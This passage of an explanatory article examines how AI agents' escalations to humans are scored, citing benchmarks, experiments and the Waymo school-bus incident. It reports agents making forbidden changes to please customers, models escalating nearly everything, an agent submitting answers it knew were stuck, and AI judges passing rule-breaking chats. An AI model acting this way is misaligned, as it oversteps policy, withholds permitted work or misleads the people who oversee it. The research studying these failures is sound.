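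The scorer doesn't distinguish either of them from an empty response. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o, because many of the tasks were deliberately impossible requests. An agent that immediately transferred every customer should get the same 38%. For the retail tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passed only 5 of 115.

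Current models score far higher than the empty agent. Sierra, which developed tau-bench, reports that frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the benchmark's older domains. But tasks that require no action can still inflate a score. If 38% of a test's tasks require no action, an agent that passes all of those and scores 80% overall has passed only 68% of the tasks that do require action.

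Faulty answer keys can also have the opposite effect, failing an agent that rightly refuses or escalates. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some of the dropped tasks had answer keys that required an action the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that isn't eligible for cancellation. Sierra has since fixed many of the original tasks, so an empty agent's pass rate may no longer be 38%.

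#### Later versions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms company whose customers have faulty phones. The score in these tasks depends only on whether the final state meets set conditions, such as a working connection. An agent therefore fails if it transfers a customer to a human when it could have fixed the phone.

A more recent successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), still instructs the simulated customer to signal when the agent transfers them. In the original tau-bench, nobody plays the employee who would take over, so its score can't measure whether a transferred customer eventually got help or whether the agent gave the employee enough information to help them.

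Customers can also push an agent into a needless transfer. *XYEval* (2026) describes an airline customer who demanded compensation although the records showed the flights had landed. The agent explained this, the customer insisted on a supervisor, and the agent gave in. If a task like that requires no change to the database, the agent would pass under the original scoring method despite the transfer.

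#### Telling a right refusal from a wrong action

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) sorts τ²-bench outcomes more finely, by whether each task required a database change and whether the agent made one.

| | Agent made a change | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| Task called for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task called for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

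A needless escalation usually counts as a missed action. An agent that guesses when it should have stopped makes a premature commitment, which an ordinary pass rate groups with every other failure. Im ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 90 tasks. Without extra safeguards, they committed prematurely in 19.3% of airline chats and 0.8% of retail chats. In the table, "correct action" means only that the agent made some change when one was due, whether or not it was the right change.

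Im also tried a safeguard that blocked doubtful changes and handed the chat to a human, but it didn't significantly reduce premature commitments. In the chats that Im traced, the model checking each change rejected valid requests because the summary it received omitted facts such as the order's status. An escalation rule can therefore create needless handoffs without significantly reducing the errors it was meant to prevent.

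Live services have no answer key, so companies often have an AI model read each chat and judge it. Im's AI judge passed 92.3% of the chats that the benchmark had failed. Two human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 chats, and the judge passed all 11. A stronger judge passed six of them. When that judge also received the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct chats. A company that relied on the weaker judge could give the same score to an agent that broke the rules to please a customer and to one that rightly escalated.

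### Putting a price on errors and escalations

Pass rates treat every error alike, even though a wrong bank transfer costs far more than a wrong film recommendation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the decision with two costs, $c_w$ for a wrong action and $c_\ell$ for the time of the person who receives an escalation. This gives Chow's rule with a handoff penalty of $c_\ell/c_w$. If $p$ is now the agent's chance of being right, it should escalate when

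$$p < \tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

With that penalty, the original agent in the 100-task example loses 10 × 4 + 30 = 70 points, the cautious agent loses 80 and the guesser loses 136. If the penalty for an error is ten times that for an escalation, the cautious agent still loses 80 points, but the original agent loses 130 and the guesser loses 340. Which agent is best therefore depends on the penalty for an error, which a pass rate leaves out.

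If the threshold for acting is 75%, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points will act when its true accuracy is 65%. The expected loss from acting is then 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, compared with 1 for escalating.

#### When models choose to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

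Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows how many times as bad as an escalation an error would have to be for this threshold to be the best choice.

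| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The figures over 100% come from extending a straight line through the data. Taken literally, they mean the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right.

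None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models hadn't been told how bad an error would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would be replacing an agent that escalates most cases with one that acts even when its chance of being right is only slightly above 50%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

#### How well models judge their own accuracy

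The researchers then removed the accuracy statements and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated 30% of cases, and had also escalated 30% when told that the accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their true average accuracies were between 75% and 80%.

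Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. It would therefore escalate many loan decisions that it could have made itself and act on comments that it should have escalated.

The measure is indirect. A model might escalate less without the statement just because nothing in its instructions mentions the chance of error. The results are better evidence of models' behaviour, which is what matters to an operator, than of their self-assessment.

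#### What improved the decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer would cost four times as much as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.0% | 64.7% |
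| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Including the costs in Qwen's prompt barely helped unless the model was also allowed to reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either the costs or added reasoning alone, possibly because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning.

Training worked better still. After training on examples of reading the stated accuracy, calculating the expected cost and comparing it with the cost of escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

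Most of that success depended on the accuracy statement. Without it, the trained model used a made-up figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios. At a cost ratio of four, where the choice depends most on the exact accuracy, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to do the calculation but not to identify when it was likely to be wrong, and real tasks rarely include an accuracy figure.

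### Choosing how much work people should review

*READY or Not*, by Chatrath and colleagues, gives escalations partial credit by assuming that people correctly decide 90% of the cases they review. The agent in the 100-task example would then score 60 + 30 × 0.9 = 87%. An agent that escalated everything would score 90%, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the share of cases sent to people.

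Their method has three steps:

1. Each agent completes all 750 audits of patient records and states its confidence in each answer.
2. On half of the audits, the researchers find the confidence threshold that sends the fewest cases to people while reaching a chosen success rate plus a margin of five percentage points.
3. They apply that threshold to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on the whole system's success rate is at least as high as the target.

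The second half matters because a threshold can fit one set of cases by luck. Across the targets that Chatrath and colleagues tried, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the margin passed the final test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

At a target success rate of 76%, GLM-5.2 needed people to review 10.9% of audits, the lowest share of the 16 agents. Its estimated success rate was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target, so it didn't qualify. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every audit to people. It used five confidence levels, and no threshold short of full review met the target plus the margin on the first half of the audits.

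Across the 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well an agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (correlation of −0.12).

#### How much depends on the reviewers

The 90% reviewer success rate is an assumption, because no clinicians reviewed the escalated audits, and it stays the same however hard those audits are. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which each agent would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If reviewers got 75% of their cases right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not, even though the two are almost equally accurate on their own.

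The method distinguishes an escalation from an answer of "indeterminate". In about a fifth of the audits, the right answer was that the record lacked the necessary data or that the medical evidence was ambiguous. An agent that gives this answer in those audits has finished the task, so counting it as a handoff would penalise a correct answer.

Each agent finishes its audit before the threshold applies, so the researchers could test many thresholds on the same saved answers. This wouldn't work for an agent that stops partway through a task to get help, because the help changes what the agent does next. Researchers would have to run or simulate the task again under each policy.

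### Agents that can ask a question and carry on

An agent can also hand off just part of a task by asking a question and then continuing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted several pieces of information in each. One database task requires the agent to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent usually discovers such gaps only after starting work.

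The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. Another AI model compares each question with a list of the missing facts, and returns either the relevant fact or a message saying the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents almost never passed without asking, so guessing gives an agent no advantage.

They prevent the opposite trick with a score called Ask-F1. *Recall* is the share of missing facts that the agent obtains, and *precision* is the share of its questions that are relevant. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

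$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that obtains 80% of the missing facts by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

The table shows results for two of the four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Missing facts obtained | Relevant questions |
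|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the pass rates are probably out of date. The size of the gap is still informative, because most coding benchmarks supply all the facts and their results would resemble the first column. A company with incomplete instructions could get results much closer to the second.

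GPT-5.3-Codex seldom escalated and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. In many of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway, so a model that detects a problem may still not escalate it.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a useful question and lost 0.1 for a useless one, plus a bonus for the share of missing facts it had found by the end. Both its questions and its pass rate improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. With those points, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A company whose engineers are busy might want a higher threshold.

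The simulated colleague answers instantly and is never wrong about the task, so the pass rates could overstate what an agent would achieve by asking real colleagues.

### What the human scores leave out

These benchmarks measure agents carefully but mostly make assumptions about people's accuracy instead of measuring it. READY assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* treats recorded human decisions and behaviour as the right answers, and its cost model leaves out errors by the person who receives an escalation. To compare agents with people, researchers need to have people attempt the tasks and decide how to handle the ones they give up on.

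Suppose people attempt the same 100 tasks as the agent in the first example. They solve 70, get 10 wrong and abandon 20. They score 70% if abandoned tasks count as failures and 87.5% if the researchers drop them. The agent scores 60% or 85.7% under the same two rules. Comparing the agent's 85.7% with people's 70% would make the agent look better than people, and comparing its 60% with their 87.5% would exaggerate the human lead. Comparing 85.7% with 87.5% isn't fair either, because the agent and the people probably gave up on different tasks.

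Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They recommend giving people and AI the same test items and comparable instructions, and reporting who took part and how researchers collected the results. Two of the most influential comparisons of AI with skilled workers come from OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

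#### METR's time horizons

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Many of the human times come from *HCAST* (Rein and colleagues, 2025), for which people skilled in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity made 563 attempts at tasks lasting from a minute to more than eight hours. They worked under the same conditions as the agents.

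Matching the conditions makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the context an employee would have. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour time horizon therefore means two hours for a skilled newcomer, and an experienced employee might do the same work in minutes.

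A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. The other 272 don't count toward task length, whether the person gave up or submitted a wrong answer.

Suppose four people try a task. One solves it in two hours, another solves it in three, and the other two fail after eight hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 2.4 hours. But the four people worked a total of 21 hours to produce two solutions, or 10.5 hours per solution. Dropping the failures makes the task look shorter and people look more reliable.

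This applies to people the same selection that produces a kept-case error rate. It favours people because it counts the agent's failures but not theirs. An agent that solves this task half the time has matched the four people's success rate, but the method credits it only with a 50% success rate on a 2.4-hour task. Still, counting every human failure as a lack of ability would be unfair, since some people may have failed because they lost interest or the pay wasn't worth the effort.

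METR kept the weak human attempts in *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI research skills, which lets readers compare an agent with the full range of human results. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and the researchers scored the quality of each result instead of only passing or failing it. The experts made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

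In January 2026 METR expanded its time-horizon tests from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. How failures are treated matters most for these long tasks, because people have more chances to go wrong or give up.

#### OpenAI's GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each wrote tasks based on real work and completed them, producing results such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared each result with an AI model's version without knowing which was which.

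Every task in the test came with finished human work. If a professional had started to write a task and couldn't complete it, the task would never have entered the test, so the human results couldn't include abandoned tasks. The AI's poor work, however, stayed in the comparison.

The professionals also had less need to ask questions, because they had written the instructions and knew the job behind them. The AI had one attempt, with only the instructions and any attached files. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI tested it on shorter instructions that left out some of the context. In an ordinary office, both a new employee and an AI agent might have asked for the missing details.

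GDPval also includes a calculation of what happens when a professional checks the AI's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. The average task took a professional 404 minutes, and checking the AI's version took 109. GPT-5's work was at least as good as the professional's in 38.8% of comparisons. Ignoring the few minutes that the AI needs, the expected time is

$$109 + (1 - 0.388) \times 404 \approx 356 \text{ minutes}.$$

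GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as a professional, but only about 1.1 times as fast once checking and repairs were included. Even that estimate assumes that the checker spots every inferior piece of work and that the professional's replacement is always good enough.

People who adapt a benchmark may also drop the human comparison. *GDPval-AA*, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses an AI judge to compare models' work with each other's. Its rankings show which models do better on the tasks, but the top model hasn't necessarily matched a professional.

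## Experiments and incidents involving the people who take over

Estimates of a whole system's error rate often rely on decisions that people made without AI, as Leibig and colleagues' did. But besides receiving a harder mix of cases, people may do worse on a case handed off to them than they would have done on the same case without a handoff.

### Too little time

Some cars drive themselves on certain roads but need the driver to take over within seconds of an alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the alert and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

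In one analysis in the review, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds across 520 takeovers, mostly in simulators. The average was shorter, at 1.14 seconds, in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, perhaps because those drivers were already watching the road. Some drivers take much longer than most, so averages are a poor guide to how much warning drivers need.

Traffic and distraction both delay drivers' responses to a takeover warning. Körber and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 7 seconds' warning at 120 km/h. Young drivers took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

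A shorter warning makes drivers respond faster but leaves them less time to do anything useful. The table shows average results at 60 km/h from an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024).

| Warning | Takeover time | Time left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

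In another experiment, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after their first input to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. If drivers here needed the same time, a 7-second warning, which researchers commonly use, would be just enough for the average driver and too short for many slower ones. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who got a 7-second warning still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

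Drivers may also take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve and then decline as warning time increases, but they don't give a single best length. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Some rate drivers higher for staying far from a collision with the obstacle ahead, but drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly.

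The human error rate for takeovers therefore varies. A system that waits until the last second to hand over drives more of the trip itself but makes the driver more likely to fail.

### What a deferral message does

An AI's deferral is itself information, which can help or hurt the person who takes over. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each person judged 80 images that an AI had deferred, and the researchers chose the images so that the AI's guess was right for half of them. People sometimes saw a message that the AI had deferred, sometimes its guess, sometimes both and sometimes neither.

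With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. When they were told only that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, possibly because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Both figures are far below the roughly 96% that individual volunteers achieved on a broader set of the project's images.

Showing people the AI's guess lowered their accuracy overall. When they saw the guess alone, right guesses raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but wrong guesses lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. People already tended to do well on the images that the AI got right, so its guesses could lower their accuracy more than raise it.

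A deferral message had a less welcome effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which call for different treatments. The clinicians handled three patients without AI and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition.

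One group saw all the AI's scores. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold a score.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Deferral message shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
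| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Replacing the wrong scores with a deferral message almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm they understood that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, but some may still have taken it that way. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions whose scores they could see.

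The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed. Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used similar tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. That suggests training could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

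The results of the two experiments may differ because each photograph needed only one answer. When the AI deferred on a photograph, people had to judge the whole case themselves, whereas the clinicians had the AI's output for some conditions but not others.

Deferral can also make one answer unusually common among the cases handed to people. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in *Too Much of the Same*. Collapsed lungs were rare in the data, but when the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing one.

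The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. The images came from the same pool, so their difficulty doesn't explain the drop. People may have expected a more even mix and switched answers after giving the same one many times in a row. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven.

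### Fading vigilance

People who review an AI agent's work often receive something that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes right, sometimes visibly failed an automatic check, and sometimes passed the check but had a hidden fault. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

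The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the pattern is real, people reviewing a more reliable agent may be less watchful and catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

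### Lost context

Someone who takes over partway through a task first has to work out what has already happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. One participant said that after missing a step, "it's hard for me to go back." One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the participants and the agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

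The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants correctly judged 77% of the agent's answers with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. A fuller record can therefore make people more confident in wrong answers they accept without making their judgements much more accurate.

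Customer-service products are also designed to pass on context. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce send the conversation history to the person who takes over, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that none of these features checks whether the person has understood what came before.

### Loss of practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." Automating routine work leaves people to supervise it, so they get less of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

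Experiments that last an hour or two can't measure the loss of skill, because skills fade over months or years. The evidence from users of AI agents is still mostly anecdotal. One of 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that "my coding skills are getting rusty". If Bainbridge was right, an error rate measured soon after an AI is introduced will come to understate the actual rate as the staff lose practice, even if the AI and its cases stay the same.

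### Too many cases at once

People can also fail because too many cases reach them at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a case from the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed replies and added to the congestion.

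A small overload can cause a long wait. Suppose 70 workers each answer one request a minute from driverless cars. If 60 requests arrive every minute, hardly anyone waits. If 100 arrive every minute for half an hour, the backlog grows to 900 requests, and the last car in line waits about 13 minutes. Even if the workers answer every request correctly, a car that blocks a junction for 13 minutes has caused a problem.

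Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is hard if workers handle each request separately. A test that sends workers one request at a time would miss both problems.

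### The school bus in Austin

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote worker in Michigan gave it wrong information, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The morning was clear and dry, and the bus was displaying flashing red lights and two stop arms. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus, and a fourth passed while the Waymo car was waiting for the worker's reply. When the Waymo car drove on, the vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

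The worker gave a wrong answer to a simple question, but the report doesn't explain why. Connection delay seems an unlikely cause if the connection was working normally. The bus was standing still, and Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that the delay for its US workers was 150 milliseconds.

The software also failed. Waymo says its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestion, but this one acted on a wrong answer about a bus it had already stopped for. The company had known about the problem for months. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software. Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating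 another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

Either a correct answer or software that rejected the wrong one would have kept the car where it was. The error therefore belongs to both the worker and the AI, and to Waymo for designing a system in which one mistaken reply could send a stopped car past a school bus. Common ways of counting errors treat the incident very differently:

| Measure | What it would include |
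|---|---|
| Crashes per mile | Nothing, because nobody crashed |
| Disengagements | Nothing, because the automated system stayed in charge |
| Kept-case error rate, leaving out rides with remote assistance | Nothing, because the ride contained a handoff |
| Kept-case error rate, including all driverless rides | One error by the AI |
| Full-coverage error rate | Unknown, because without a reply the car might have waited or driven on |
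| Remote workers' error rate | One error by the worker |
| Whole-system error rate | One error |

The error rate for the whole system should count the incident only once. A company that adds its AI's errors to its workers' errors could count the incident twice, and a company that blames only the worker could leave it off the AI's record.

Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally that morning. A fair comparison with people would need to count the drivers who stopped for such buses as well as those who didn't.

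### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on a nearby person who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person similarly protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make serious mistakes. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators were acting on misleading information.

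Some of the coverage of the Austin incident fits her argument. The NTSB said in its preliminary report that it was still working out the probable cause, but two days later the trade publication School Bus Fleet ran the inaccurate headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

Other parts of the case fit Elish's definition less well. The remote worker couldn't steer the car but replied just before it moved off, and so had more influence than the definition suggests. Federal investigators also scrutinised Waymo. The company is a party to the NTSB investigation, and the road safety regulator had opened its own inquiry in October 2025 into the cars' behaviour around school buses, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* describes. The case therefore supports the weaker claim that some people will blame the nearest person before the facts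 are known.

According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), one reason the nearest operator may be blamed is that they are often the easiest person to sue. That seems less likely here, since Waymo is a large and obvious target for a lawsuit.

An experiment with a simulated drone suggests another reason. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised the drone while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one action. People with fewer choices did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible than people with more choices did.

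### Handoffs that reduce errors

Handoffs can work well when people get a clear problem early enough to solve it. In Alibaba's customer-service experiment, Wang and colleagues found that human workers maintained service quality when the agent escalated a request it couldn't handle. They were less successful when the agent escalated a chat because the customer was already frustrated, and they sent fewer messages and searched less actively for a solution. When supervisors chose to step in earlier, they kept up more of their effort and limited the fall in quality.

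The design of the handoff matters in cars too. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts shortened takeover times by 64.7% and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view, by 14.8%. A faster takeover leaves more time to react to the danger, though it isn't always better.

Involving people before the agent has finished may help with office work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that breaks its work into steps that users can inspect and change. Users found errors they would have missed in a review at the end. Feedback may also help. The programmers in the coding experiment fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though some of that gain may have come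 from practice.

Even critics of remote assistance accept that it can be useful. In a letter calling for a federal investigation, Senator Markey wrote that remote workers may be "an important redundancy mechanism" for self-driving cars (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Handoffs can reduce errors even when people do somewhat worse than usual. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, people made 30.5 errors on the 200 cases they received, while the AI would have made 46. If the handoff raised people's error rate in the same proportion as in the clinicians' experiment, where it rose from 38% to 45%, they would make about 36 errors, still about 10 fewer than the AI. But an evaluator who ignored this effect would expect the handoffs to prevent 15.5 errors, over 50% more than they actually would.

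## How to design a comparison with people under matched conditions

Suppose an insurer receives 52,000 household claims a year for losses such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles. An AI agent reads each claim and the policy, decides whether to pay, and escalates the claims it is unsure about to human claims handlers. To keep the arithmetic simple, each decision is either to pay or refuse, and only the agent starts handoffs.

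The insurer's claims follow the earlier 1,000-case example, so a fifth of them are hard. The agent keeps 80% of all claims and errs on 3.75% of those, while people would err on 2.19% of the same claims. The insurer doesn't know this yet, but the six steps below would let it find out.

### Step 1: Choose the question

The insurer could ask three different questions, and each needs different data.

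| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Does the agent err less than people on the claims it keeps? | Both sides' decisions on the claims the agent keeps |
| Would the agent err less than people on all claims? | Both sides' decisions on every claim, including what the agent would have decided on those it escalates |
| Do people with the agent err less than people alone? | Results from two working services, one with the agent and one without |

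A single test in which the agent and people decide the same claims can answer the first two questions but not the third, because handlers may decide an escalated claim differently from one that reached them the usual way, as the clinicians did when an AI deferred to them.

To answer the third question, the insurer has to run both services side by side and assign claims to them at random. It should also give each service its own handlers. If the same people worked for both, about five in six of their claims would still come from the ordinary mix, and the trial would not measure the effect of spending all day on hard claims.

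### Step 2: Fix the definitions before the test

A case could be one claim, from the first report to the final decision, including any reopening. An error would be paying a claim that the policy excludes or refusing one that it covers. A real insurer would also need a tolerance for differences in the amount paid, so that a £3 disagreement over the value of a used bicycle doesn't count as an error.

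A handoff is any point at which a handler decides or advises. The insurer must also choose how to count handoffs in the agent's error rate. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, guidance for studies of medical tests, lists the main options. The error rate is 3.75% if escalated claims are left out, 3% if they all count as right, and 23% if they all count as wrong. An insurer that chose after seeing the results could therefore pick the lowest rate.

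The agent's version, instructions and confidence threshold should also stay fixed. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test on fresh cases if anyone changes the escalation policy after seeing the results. If only the assumed cost of a handler's time changes, the insurer can redo the calculation from saved results.

### Step 3: Give both sides the same claims

The insurer should draw a random sample from all incoming claims, including any kinds it normally keeps away from the agent. If it took the first 2,000 claims in January instead, the sample would contain too many burst pipes. Medical researchers have similar rules. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out what such studies should report. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*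 has items on whether researchers chose patients at random and whether the data match the mix of disease expected in use.

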